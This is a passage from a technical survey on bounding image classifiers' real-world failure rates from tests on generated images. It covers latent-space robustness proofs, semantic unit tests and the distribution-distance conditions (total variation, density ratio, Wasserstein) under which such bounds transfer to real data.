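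In 2020, Zhang, Chen, Gu and Evans avoided this difficulty in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* by using a conditional generator, which has a separate latent distribution for each class. A perfect classifier therefore need not divide any of these distributions. The failure set then limits robustness. If a classifier fails on 1% of a class, the same inequality shows that at least 9% of the class lies within a latent distance of 1 from a failure, and at least 37% within a distance of 2. Zhang and colleagues calculated such limits for two image benchmarks and found that the best available classifiers were much less robust than the limits would allow.

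This counts against the idea that smooth generation explains why existing classifiers are so easy to fool. It does not show how robust a classifier of real photographs could be, because the reply shares the main assumption of the work it answers, that a generator captures the data distribution. The calculation also needs a value for L. A value that holds across the whole latent space of a large network would probably be too high to give a useful limit, so the calculation uses estimates of how fast the images change near typical latent vectors. If these estimates are too high, the limits are too loose and the gap looks larger than it is. If generated images are cleaner and more alike than photographs, the limits could be too high or too low for real images.

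### Proofs along a line of latent vectors

Sampling can show that failures are rare but not that they are absent. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) replaces sampling with a proof that covers every image generated along a line. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turn an image into a latent vector and back again. The autoencoder encodes a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and points on the line between the two latent vectors decode to the same head at intermediate angles. The paper's program, ApproxLine, checks whether a classifier for an attribute such as baldness gives the same output for every image decoded from that line.

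ApproxLine follows the line itself, whereas earlier verification methods enclose the images in a convex region. Such a region must contain the pixel-by-pixel average of any two of its images. The average of a face and its mirror image looks like a double exposure, and no useful statement holds for a region that includes it. The networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so each layer bends a straight line only at certain points. ApproxLine splits the line at those points and passes the pieces to the next layer. Because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, it encloses groups of short neighboring pieces in boxes and follows the boxes from then on.

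Each piece or box has a weight, the share of the original line that it represents. At the end, the program adds up the weights of everything wholly on the correct side of the classifier's border, which gives a lower bound on the share of the line that the classifier gets right. Adding the weights of everything at least partly on the correct side gives an upper bound. In a worked example, a box with weight 0.6 lies wholly on the correct side and a segment with weight 0.4 crosses the border, so the share is between 0.6 and 1. Measuring how much of that segment is on each side would narrow the range.

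These bounds have no sampling error and need no confidence level, and Mirman and colleagues computed them for networks with nearly 100,000 units. But they apply only to a uniform distribution on one line. In a latent space with two or more dimensions, a single line has zero probability under the generator's normal distribution, so finding no failures on even a large number of lines does not determine Q(F). Whether the bounds apply to real heads also depends on the decoder. If it never produces the shadow that falls across a face as the head turns, the proof does not cover faces with that shadow.

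### Semantic unit tests

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, a system meant to provide proofs that a buyer of a classifier can understand. Its tests are modeled on unit tests in software engineering. For example, a test might require an accuracy above 95% for faces turned less than a certain angle from the camera. Formally, an encoder e extracts the angle from an image, and the test requires a condition on the classifier's output to hold for every image x with e(x) in a given range.

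Passing the range through the generator and then the classifier would make the bounds very wide, because they would expand into thousands of pixels. AuditAI therefore trains the classifier and the generator with a shared encoder. The classifier first turns an image into a latent vector and then turns the latent vector into a label, and the proof covers only the second step. It uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can take when the latent vector varies within the range. If the lowest output for the correct class is above the highest output for every other class, nothing in the range changes the label. According to the paper's theorem, an auditor can do this calculation around the latent vector of any given image. A failed attempt does not show that the label changes within the range, since the bounds may be too loose.

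Because the classifier also processes real photographs through the shared encoder, the proof covers any real photograph whose latent vector falls in the verified range, even one that the generator could not produce. What the proof means still depends on the generator, because someone has to establish that moving along one latent coordinate really turns the face and that the correct label stays the same throughout.

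AuditAI's advice for deployment extends beyond what its theorem covers. Each proof varies one coordinate of one training image's code, with the others held fixed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues combine the resulting small ranges into one range for the user by averaging their endpoints and widening the result by one standard deviation on each side. Suppose the codes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each proof covers 0.1 on either side of a code. The user's range is then −1.1 to 1.1. A new photograph with a value of 0.5 passes the check, but its other coordinates will almost certainly differ from those of every verified image, so no proof applies to it.

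The experiments covered ImageNet, chest X-rays, faces and pictures of towers. On ImageNet, at a verified accuracy of 88%, the classifiers tolerated pixel changes 25% larger than those tolerated by classifiers with certified training against such changes. The gains on the other three datasets were between 19% and 24%. Human judges could not tell the generated images from real ones for variations up to 62% of the nominal pixel values. This is evidence that the variations are realistic, but it doesn't show how often they occur in use.

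### An aircraft on a generated runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of latent-space proof to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on the wing, each reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The controller outputs a position and a heading instead of a class, but the generator has the same role as it does for a classifier.

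They trained a generator with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading, and two latent numbers that capture other variation, such as where the painted dashes fall. Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, which is small enough for verification software. They then divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the software found the range of steering angles that the generated images could cause, and they used this range to work out every cell that the aircraft could enter next. Repeating this step showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the correct heading, it settles near the center within 16 seconds.

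Katz and colleagues state that the proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. It doesn't cover all of these, because images from the edge of the latent space had visible defects and they restricted both latent numbers from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8. The generator draws these numbers uniformly and independently, so the restricted range accounts for 64% of its usual output. They report that the restricted output matches the training images almost as well.

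A proof about every generated image requires less of the generator than a failure rate does. If the generator could produce every real image, the proof would carry over even if it produced them in the wrong proportions. But four inputs can produce only a four-dimensional surface in a space of 128 pixel values, and a real picture with a little camera noise will not lie exactly on it. Katz and colleagues therefore computed the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. Changing one pixel from white to black is a distance of 1. Their measure of recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance. It correctly detected mode collapse in a second generator, which produced only the stretches of runway between the painted dashes.

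High recall does not complete the argument, because the distances are measured to the generator's own training images, 10,000 views of a single 200-meter stretch of runway, and a generator will usually come closer to those than to new views. The training images also came from a flight simulator, so the study never compared the generator's output with images from a real camera. And a controller can react differently to two images that are close together, so a proof for a generated image does not cover the images near it. Covering them would require a proof about a small region around each generated image, and Katz and colleagues leave combining the generator with pixel noise to future work.

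Their method also restricted the choice of generator. The software worked only with networks made of piecewise linear units, so they had to train a smaller network to imitate their GAN. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) relaxes this requirement, which makes more realistic generators available for such proofs. It handles generators that pass each pixel through an S-shaped function, which the verifier has to enclose between straight lines. Enclosing the function closely for every pixel would create far too many cases, so the method starts with a crude enclosure and refines it only where the answer depends on it.

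### Robustness of nearly all confident predictions

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) returned to sampling in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*. They asked how often a classifier is confident about an image but not robust on it. Robustness here means that small changes to the image don't change the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A classifier can pass with answers that are confident, robust and wrong, so the guarantee does not limit the failure rate.

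For each sampled image, they record the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. An attack or a verification program supplies the distance. If it comes from an attack, the guarantee depends on the attack's strength, since a stronger attack might find a closer image. A tester then picks a confidence level κ and a distance ρ. The counterexamples are the images with a confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, which fill one corner of a plot of the two numbers.

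If the tester fixed κ and ρ in advance, the limit for a test with no failures would apply, and about 53,000 images without a counterexample would show with 99.5% confidence that counterexamples have a probability below 1 in 10,000. Blohm and colleagues want the tester to be able to choose κ and ρ after seeing the results, so the sample must be an ε-net with ε = 0.0001, meaning that it contains at least one image from every corner region whose probability is 1 in 10,000 or more. Because corner regions have a simple shape, 989,534 images are enough, about 19 times as many as for a single fixed corner. As with the binomial limit, this number does not depend on the size of the image or the network.

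The last step turns this into a bound on confident predictions. If at least a share p of all images reach the confidence level κ, the share of those images that can be fooled by a change smaller than ρ is below ε/p. With p = 0.01, a million images are therefore enough to show that fewer than 1% of the confident predictions can be fooled by a change smaller than ρ.

The theorem assumes independent draws from the real distribution, and Blohm and colleagues did not have a million of them. They instead added Gaussian noise to photographs held out from training to make as many variants as they needed, which is a very simple generator. For CIFAR-10, they started from 10,000 photographs and made about 99 noisy copies of each. As with many images made from a few prompts, the guarantee holds for the generator's distribution, but the copies provide much less evidence about new photographs than the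 same number of independent photographs would. By the same formula, 10,000 independent photographs would support an ε no smaller than about 0.007, which would raise the limit from 1% to 72%.

A further theorem in the paper gives the price of such a mismatch. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of images. The limit on the share of fragile predictions then rises from ε/p to

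(ε + Λ) / (p − Λ)

With the values above, a distance of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a distance of about 0.005 raises it to 100%, where it excludes nothing. Noisy copies of 10,000 photographs almost certainly differ from the real distribution by more than that, because every copy resembles one of the 10,000 and most new photographs do not.

In practice the bounds were much more reliable than this. Blohm and colleagues compared them with real test images in 230 trials on 40 networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 or on handwritten digits. In 211 trials the test images were consistent with the bounds at every confidence level. The failures were small, with at most 1.7% of the confident predictions less robust than stated, against a limit of 1%. Several failures came from the same split of the data, which suggests that those held-out images were unusual. The evidence that the bounds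 apply to real images therefore comes from 10,000 real test images per dataset rather than from the theorem, which would require a value for Λ that the experiments did not measure.

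## How closely the generator must match the real images

After 20 failures in 10,000 generated images, a tester knows with 95% confidence that Q(F) is at most 0.29%. Getting a limit on the real failure rate P(F) from this requires an assumption about how P and Q relate. There are several ways to measure the distance between two distributions. A small distance by one measure gives a useful limit on P(F), but by another measure the distance can be small even if the classifier gets every real image wrong.

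### The exact condition

A test of one classifier requires only that its failure rate be the same on real and generated images, P(F) = Q(F). For example, the generator can produce too many sunny scenes without biasing the estimate if the classifier fails equally often on sunny and cloudy ones.

Agreement for every possible classifier requires much more. Suppose each real image has one correct label. A perfect classifier then has a real failure rate of zero. If its generator failure rate is also zero, the generator's labels must be correct too. Now take any set A of images, and a classifier that is wrong on every image in A and right on all others. Its failure rates are P(A) and Q(A), so these must be equal. Since A can be any set, P and Q must be the same distribution. (The assumption about labels matters. If the labels were coin flips between two classes, every classifier would fail half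 the time under both distributions, however different the images were.)

Most testers need something in between, because they care about a limited class H of classifiers, such as the hundred versions that a developer might deploy. The discrepancy over H is the largest mismatch error that any classifier in the class can have:

disc_H(P, Q) = max over f in H of |P(F_f) − Q(F_f)|

where F_f is the failure set of f. With one classifier in H, the discrepancy is simply the size of its mismatch error. Adding classifiers can only increase it.

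*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) divides the image-label pairs into regions and compares a fixed classifier's loss on real and generated examples from the same region. If each region contains the same share of the real examples as of the generated ones, the two failure rates differ by at most the average loss difference within regions, even if the images themselves don't match. But the average compares randomly chosen examples, so it is above zero even for a perfect generator unless the regions separate failures from successes. For example, with a single region and a failure rate of 0.2% under both distributions, the classifier fails on exactly one example in about 0.4% of real-generated pairs, so the upper bound on the real rate is about 0.2% + 0.4% = 0.6%. If the shares differ, the paper's upper bound applies to the average of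 the regions' real failure rates weighted by the generator's shares, which can be far from P(F).

### Total variation distance

Because the total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference in probability over all sets of image-label pairs, it limits the difference for the failure set:

|P(F) − Q(F)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

*Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) gives an equivalent definition of total variation distance. If real examples are paired with generated ones so that as many pairs as possible are identical, the distance is the share of pairs that still differ. When the distance is 0.01, the classifier does equally well on both members of at least 99% of the pairs, and at worst it fails on the real member of all the others. The limit in the running example therefore rises from 0.29% to 1.29%. The confidence level stays at 95% because the extra 1% is assumed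 rather than estimated.

No tighter bound is possible from the total variation distance alone. With a shared labelling rule, a classifier that fails on exactly the images more likely under P than under Q has a mismatch error equal to that distance. In the example of the generator that never produces snow-covered signs, such signs make up 1% of real images, so the distance is 0.01. If the classifier failed on all of them instead of half, the real failure rate would be 1.198%, close to the 1.2% that the bound allows.

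The generator must match the real images just as closely even if the tester only worries that the failure rate is higher on real images than on generated ones. As *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* also points out, the distance stays the same if the definition counts only sets that are more likely under P than under the other distribution, because a set that is less likely under P has a complement that is more likely by the same amount.

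The additive bound can support a claim about rare failures only if the distance is smaller than the claimed rate. To claim a real failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs a distance below 1 in 10,000, even if the classifier never fails on a generated image. With a distance of 0.01, the upper bound on the real failure rate would still be just over 1% after a billion generated images without a failure.

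### A cap on the density ratio

A tester can support much smaller claims by assuming a limit on how much the generator underrepresents anything. Let r(x, y) be the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the image x with label y is under P than under Q. If Q covers P, meaning that Q gives positive probability to every set to which P does, then

P(F) = average over Q of r(x, y) × 1[f(x) ≠ y]

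*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) relies on this identity, which has the same form as importance sampling. Each generated failure counts r times. If r never exceeds M, no failure counts more than M times, and

P(F) ≤ M × Q(F)

With M = 5, the limit of 0.29% becomes 1.45%. The real failure rate reaches M × Q(F) when the ratio equals M on the whole failure set. For example, suppose four out of five generated images show things that never occur in use, and the remaining fifth matches reality exactly. The ratio is then 5 for the realistic images and 0 for the others. If all 20 failures are among the 2,000 realistic images, the classifier fails on 1% of them, which is five times the overall rate of 0.2%.

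The total variation distance in this example is 0.8, and the additive bound says nothing useful. The generator without snow has the opposite problem. Its distance is only 0.01, but the ratio has no cap, because Q gives snowy signs a probability of zero. A combined bound handles both:

P(F) ≤ M × Q(F) + P(r > M)

The last term is the share of real examples that the generator underrepresents by more than a factor of M or misses entirely. The generator without snow produces all other signs slightly too often, so M can be 0.99. The limit is then 0.99 × 0.29% + 1%, or about 1.29%.

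The ratio can be capped even when a tester deliberately oversamples a class. In the earlier GREAT Score example, a disease that affects 1% of patients made up half of the test. If the generated images within each class match real images, the ratio is 0.02 for sick patients and 1.98 for healthy patients. The real failure rate is then at most 1.98 times the measured rate. A tester who knows the class proportions can calculate the real rate directly by weighting the failures in each class by these ratios.

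Because the bound multiplies Q(F) by M, testing more images without a failure always tightens it. To claim a real rate below 1 in 10,000 with M = 5, the tester must show that Q(F) is below 1 in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 images without a failure. Multiplicative bounds are uncommon in domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that learn from one distribution and are used on another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of results, of which 18 add a distance to the error and only three multiply the error by a factor. Many of these results concern training, where the error is usually large enough that an added percentage point matters less.

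### When the ratio has no practical cap

In high dimensions, even a slight mismatch can make M very large. For example, 32 × 32 color images of a single scene might have independent Gaussian noise in each of their 3,072 pixel values. If the generator's noise has a standard deviation 1% larger than the camera's and everything else matches, then M is 1.01 to the power of 3,072, or about 2 × 10¹³. But the ratio gets this large only for images with almost no noise, which neither the camera nor the generator is likely to produce.

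The second moment of the ratio, S, is the average of r² under Q. In this example it is only about 1.8. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of a product is at most the product of the averages of the two squares. Applying this to r and the failure indicator gives

P(F) ≤ √(S × Q(F))

With S = 2, the limit of 0.29% becomes √(2 × 0.0029), or about 7.6%. Because of the square root, a hundredfold reduction in Q(F) reduces the limit only tenfold, which weakens the guarantee for rare failures.

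Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a family of bounds that runs from this one to the cap M. For any α above 1,

P(F) ≤ (average over Q of r^α)^(1/α) × Q(F)^(1 − 1/α)

Setting α = 2 gives the square root, and letting α grow indefinitely gives M × Q(F). Higher moments give tighter limits if they are not too large. If the average of r⁴ is 20, the limit in the running example is 2.6%.

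A slightly different argument improves the square root. *A New Lower Bound for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Based on Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins Bound* (2019) includes an inequality that compares the difference between two averages with the variance under one of the distributions. For the failure indicator it becomes

P(F) ≤ Q(F) + √((S − 1) × Q(F) × (1 − Q(F)))

This limit equals Q(F) when S = 1, because P and Q are then identical. With Q(F) = 0.29% and S = 2, it is 5.7%. The limit cannot be lowered much. Mansour and colleagues construct a real distribution by multiplying the probability of every failure by the same factor and scaling everything else down. For the same Q(F) and a second moment of at most 2, their construction has a real failure rate of 5.4%, almost 19 times the rate in the test.

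The table compares the conditions. The last column shows how many generated images the classifier would have to classify, with no errors, for us to conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate on real images is below 1 in 1,000.

| Assumed relation between P and Q | Limit on the real rate when Q(F) ≤ 0.29% | Images without a failure needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| P(F) = Q(F) | 0.29% | about 3,000 |
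| Total variation distance ≤ 0.0005 | 0.34% | about 6,000 |
| Total variation distance ≤ 0.01 | 1.29% | no number is enough |
| Density ratio ≤ 5 | 1.45% | about 15,000 |
| Second moment ≤ 2, square-root bound | 7.6% | about 6 million |

A finite second moment is also a stronger condition than it may appear. In the noise example, raising the generator's excess noise from 1% to 5% increases S from 1.8 to about 600,000, and the bound then allows any real failure rate.

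These conditions are easier to meet for a summary of each example than for the raw pixels. The summary has to determine whether the classifier fails. The label plus either the classifier's scores or the outputs of one of its inner layers is enough. All the bounds then hold with the distributions of the summary in place of P and Q, and none of the distances can be larger than before. For example, extra pixel noise that barely changes the scores also barely changes these distances. However, generated images that match the real ones on one classifier's scores may not match them on another's.

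### What a shared labelling rule adds

The conditions so far concern images and labels jointly. If P and Q share a labelling rule, so that a given image has the same label under both, comparing the image distributions is enough. The density ratio of an image-label pair then equals the density ratio of the image, and the total variation distance between P and Q equals the distance between their image distributions. Odunlami and colleagues assume a shared labelling rule, as do Mansour and colleagues in their main theorems.

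Without a shared labeling rule, even perfect images may not be enough. Suppose the generator reproduces the real images exactly but gives a random 1% of them a wrong label. The total variation distance is 0.01, so the additive bound grows by one percentage point. The density ratio is at most 1/0.99, which by itself raises the multiplicative bound by only about 1%, but the wrong labels also raise Q(F), because a correct answer now counts as a failure about 1% of the time. If the wrong labels all fall on one kind of image, and those images never receive their correct label, the density ratio is unbounded.

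Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, treat the labels separately. Their bound adds a distance between the images and the average difference between the two labelling rules. (They define the distance as twice the total variation distance, so their bound is looser than necessary.)

A tester can apply the same labelling rule to real and generated images by having people label the generated ones under the instructions used for the real ones. Relabelling only the apparent failures isn't enough, because it misses images where the classifier agrees with a wrong label and so appears to succeed.

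A shared rule also makes it possible to use a smaller distance. Ben-David and colleagues call the total variation distance "overly strict" because it considers every set of images, including sets on which no plausible classifier would fail. Let t be the shared labelling rule. The failure set contains the images on which f and t disagree. If t belongs to a limited class H of functions, such as those that a network of a certain size can compute, then

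|P(F) − Q(F)| ≤ max over g in H of |P(f ≠ g) − Q(f ≠ g)|

Here H is the set of possible labelling rules and f is the classifier under test. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) calls this the disparity discrepancy. Apart from a factor of two, the earlier HΔH-divergence of Ben-David and colleagues is the same quantity maximized over f as well, so it gives a looser bound. Neither requires labels, because both compare only how often two functions disagree. Both grow with H, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that such a divergence becomes the total variation distance when H is rich enough.

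If no function in H matches the labels exactly, the bound needs an extra term, λ, the smallest value of P(F_g) + Q(F_g) for any g in H. This term accounts for g's disagreement with the correct labels under both distributions. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that λ is zero if both distributions share a labelling rule that belongs to H. Otherwise, λ can easily be too large for the bound to be useful when failures are rare. If the best function in H fails on 0.5% of real images and 0.5% of generated images, λ is 1%, and the bound cannot show that the real failure rate is below 1%.

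### Why a small Wasserstein distance is not enough

The Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance that generated images must move to match the real ones, can measure realism. A small W does not by itself guarantee similar failure rates on generated and real images, because a classifier can fail on only one of two nearly identical images, and W does not limit how often this happens.

Suppose a camera stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the value in the top left corner is always even. A generator reproduces the camera's images perfectly, except that it adds one to that value, which makes it odd. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance is 1/255, or about 0.004, and no person could see the difference. A classifier that is right when the corner value is odd and wrong when it is even would have a generator failure rate of zero and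 a real failure rate of 100%.

This works because the two distributions have no images in common, so their total variation distance is 1. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) gives a simple geometric example in which the real distribution lies on a vertical line and the generator's lies on a parallel line at a distance θ. The Wasserstein distance is θ, which can be arbitrarily small, but the total variation distance is 1 unless the lines coincide. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) explains that the two distances differ because total variation ignores how far probability would have to move.

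A classifier's failure rates can differ widely between two distributions even when they cover the same range of images and the Wasserstein distance between them is small. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) compares a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with one whose density is 1 + sin(2πnx), which forms n narrow stripes of higher probability. The Wasserstein distance between them is 1/(2πn), which approaches zero as n grows. But a classifier that fails exactly where the sine is positive would have a failure rate of 50% under the uniform distribution and 82% under the striped one, for every n. The density ratio does give a valid bound. If the uniform distribution is the generator, the ratio never exceeds 2, so the failure rate under the striped distribution can be at most 2 × 50%, and 82% is within that limit.

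*GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves that a small total variation distance forces a small Wasserstein distance if all distances between images are bounded. It also proves a converse for finite sets of images, where any two different images are at least some minimum distance apart. Digital images meet this condition, with a minimum distance of 1/255 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. If the same rule labels the real and generated images, the total variation distance is therefore at most 255 times the Wasserstein distance W. To guarantee a total variation distance of 0.01, W would have to be below 0.00004. That is equivalent to changing one pixel value by one step in one image out of a hundred, and no generator of photographs is likely to come that close.

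### The part of reality that the generator misses

Odunlami and colleagues turn this observation into theorems for two-class classifiers. They split the real distribution into a part that the generator covers and a part that it misses, to which Q gives probability zero. A classifier could give the best possible answer on the covered part and the opposite answer on the missed part. On generated images it would be as good as the best possible classifier, because the generator never produces an image on which the two differ.

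A neural network might not be able to compute this classifier exactly, so Odunlami and colleagues assume only that some network of the chosen type agrees with it on all but a share ε of both real and generated images. Their theorem states that this network's error is within ε of the best possible on generated images and within ε of the worst possible on the real images the generator misses. If the correct labels are certain and the generator misses 1% of real images, the network gets at least 1% − ε of all real images wrong. If the generator misses all of them, the real failure rate is at least 1 − ε. The theorem does not require a minimum Wasserstein distance, so it applies even when every missed image lies very close to a generated one.

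The result doesn't imply that ordinary training would produce such a network. It matters for testing because two classifiers can behave identically on every image a generator can produce and still have very different failure rates on real images. No test or other calculation that uses only the generated images can tell them apart.

How much a generator misses depends partly on its design. A GAN, like the runway generator, usually has far fewer inputs than pixels and cannot reproduce camera noise exactly, so Odunlami and colleagues expect coverage to fail for GANs. They are less sure about diffusion models and normalizing flows, which may give every image a positive density. That would guarantee coverage, but the ratio could still be large, as the noise example shows.

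When Q covers P, Odunlami and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on generated images also learns to classify real ones. If the density ratio has a cap, the part of their bound that depends on the number n of training images shrinks like n^(−1/4), as it would with real images. If the ratio has only a finite second moment, that part shrinks like n^(−1/8). Halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as many images in the first case and 256 times as many in the second. Both the slower rate and the square root in the testing bound arise because the proofs have to allow for errors concentrated where the ratio is highest.

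### Counting near-failures

A limit based on the Wasserstein distance becomes possible if the classifier's scores change gradually and the tester counts near-failures as well as failures. For an image with label y, let the lead m be the classifier's score for y minus its highest score for any other class. The classifier fails when the lead is zero or less, if a tie counts as a failure. Suppose the classifier is Lipschitz, which here means that the lead changes by at most L per unit of pixel change. For any margin γ above zero,

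P(F) ≤ Q(m < γ) + L × W/γ

The proof pairs each real image with a generated image that has the same label, so that the average distance within pairs is W. Suppose the classifier fails on the real image. If the generated image is less than γ/L away, its lead is below γ, and it counts as a near-failure. Otherwise, the pair is at least γ/L apart, and because the average distance is W, this can be true of at most a share L × W/γ of the pairs. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

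Here W must be the least average distance over pairings of images with the same label. If the classes occur in different proportions under P and Q, or some labels are wrong, no pairing can match every label. The bound then needs another term for the share of pairs whose labels differ. This term may still be needed when the same rule labels images from both P and Q, because two similar images can have different correct labels.

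Suppose 60 of the 10,000 generated images have a lead below γ = 0.5, including the 20 failures. The exact binomial limit for 60 in 10,000 is 0.74%. With L = 1 and W = 0.001, the second term adds 0.2%, so the failure rate on real images is at most 0.94% with 95% confidence. The tester has to choose γ before seeing the results, or use the union bound over a list of values. A larger γ shrinks the second term, but more images then count as near-failures.

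A tester can also avoid a sharp cutoff. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) shows that the average of a loss can rise by at most its Lipschitz constant times the Wasserstein distance. The failure indicator has no Lipschitz constant, but the tester can replace it with a score that falls steadily from 1 at a lead of zero to 0 at a lead of γ. This score has a Lipschitz constant of L/γ, and its average over the generated images is never higher than the share of near-failures. Because the score can take values between 0 and 1, the tester has to replace the exact binomial limit with Hoeffding's inequality or something similar.

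For photographs, the Wasserstein distance W is the main obstacle. Noise with a standard deviation of 1% in each of 3,072 pixel values moves an image by about 0.55. A generator that reproduced every scene perfectly but left out the noise would have a W of about 0.55. With L = 1 and γ = 0.5, the second term would be 110%.

This is partly because the formula uses only the average distance, so it has to allow for a few pairs that are very far apart, whereas noise moves every image by nearly the same amount. If the tester can assume that every pair is less than 0.6 apart, the second term disappears, and P(F) is at most the share of generated images with a lead below 0.6 × L. This assumption fails if the generated images lack snow, because a real snowy sign then has no close partner among them.

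The bound can also be tightened using only the average. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) describes the worst real distribution within a Wasserstein distance W of Q. To construct it, one moves generated images into the failure set, starting with those nearest to a failure, until the average movement reaches W. The worst-case real failure rate is then the probability under Q that an image lies within a certain distance of a failure. This result holds for any classifier, but finding that distance requires knowing how far each generated image is from the nearest failure. The Lipschitz constant L gives a lower bound on these distances, because an image with a lead of m is at least m/L away from any failure with the same label.

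Odunlami and colleagues repair their negative result in a similar way, again for two classes. Around each generated image that the classifier gets right, they draw a ball small enough that neither the classifier's answer nor the best possible answer can change inside it. The classifier therefore gives the best possible answer on every real image inside a ball, so its error on real images exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the share of real images outside all the balls. This bound holds even if the generator covers none of the real images.

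The size of each ball depends on two Lipschitz constants. A developer can limit the classifier's constant during training, but the other describes how quickly the correct label becomes uncertain as an image changes, which training cannot change. The theorem also requires every label to have some minimum probability κ for every image, so even the best classifier fails at a rate above κ. The theorem can therefore support a real failure rate below 0.1% only if κ is also below 0.1%.

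They prove a second bound that uses the Wasserstein distance directly, but it contains a square root:

excess real error ≤ constant × √(a + b + L′ × W)

Here, a is the error from the limits of the network type, b is the error from finite training data, and L′ combines the Lipschitz constants of the classifier and the labels. Even if a and b were zero and L′ × W were only 0.0001, the bound would be about 1.4%. Forcing the classifier to change more gradually lowers L′ but raises a, because such a network may be unable to fit the labels. Odunlami and colleagues call the steps that lead to the square root very pessimistic and recommend the bound based on balls instead.

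## Whether the match can be proved or tested

The limit of 0.29% on Q(F) gives a limit on P(F) only if the tester can justify a figure such as "total variation distance at most 0.01". That figure could come from a theorem about what generative models learn, or from comparing generated images with real ones. The theorems depend on quantities that nobody can measure for a deployed generator. The comparisons can show that the two distributions are far apart, but they can't show that the distributions are close, which is what the tester needs to know.

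### What GAN theorems assume and bound

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation*, bounded the gap between a GAN's output and the real distribution after training on n real images. To measure the gap, they average a function over the real distribution and over the generated one, and take the largest difference that any function in a chosen class produces. The number β says how smooth the functions in the class are. At β = 1 the gap is the Wasserstein distance, apart from a constant factor. The expected gap is at most a constant times

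n^(−β/(2β+d)) × (ln n)²

where d is the number of values that make up an image.

With a million training images, β = 1 and d = 20, the exponent is −1/22 and the first factor is about 0.53. Reducing that factor to 0.01 would take 10⁴⁴ images. The squared logarithm, which is about 190 for a million images, and the unknown constant make the bound larger still. A d of 20 is also very small for images, because d in the theorem is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the first factor with a million training images is 0.996.

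A larger β improves the rate. With β = 20 and d = 20, the first factor is 0.01 at a million images. But the gap is then measured only with very smooth functions, and a classifier's failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure set. Even at β = 1 the class excludes functions with such jumps, so two distributions can be a small Wasserstein distance apart and still have very different failure rates.

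The assumptions are also hard to reconcile with photographs. The real images must fill a convex region, with a density above some positive number everywhere in it. The average of any two photographs, which looks like a double exposure, would then have to be a reasonably likely photograph itself. The generator must take as many latent numbers as an image has pixel values, but StyleGAN2 takes 512. Training must also reach the exact optimum of the contest between generator and discriminator, and mode collapse is a well-known sign that it has not.

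*Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination* (Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan, 2020) assumes that a smooth function turns a small number of hidden variables into real images, possibly with some noise. It does not need the density or the convex region. Its bound on the Wasserstein distance shrinks like n^(−1/d), where d is now the number of hidden variables. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels, the paper cites an estimate of about 14 for d. A million images then give a factor of 0.37, again before constants. This theorem also assumes that training reaches its minimum, and it adds a term for the error of the best generator the network could represent.

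A program that stores the n training images and returns one at random would meet the same bound, because its distance from the real distribution is that of the training sample, and the bound contains twice that distance. So a small Wasserstein bound does not exclude a generator that has memorized its training set. If the classifier trained on the same photographs and labels them all correctly, it would never fail on that generator's images, whatever its failure rate on real images. Schreuder and colleagues rule out such a program by allowing only smooth generators, and they note that its total variation distance from any distribution with a density is 1.

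### What diffusion theorems assume and bound

Some theorems about diffusion models bound the total variation distance itself. They concern the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images and is unrelated to a classifier's scores. The score points from a noisy image towards more probable ones, and the sampling program follows it to remove noise. A network learns the score by predicting the noise added to real images.

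Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved that, up to a constant factor,

TV(P, Q) ≤ √K × e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + Lmh) × √T + ε√T

Here T is the length of the noising process, h is the size of each step back, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real images from pure noise, m is the typical size of an image, and L limits how fast the score changes. The error ε is the root mean square difference between the learned score and the true score.

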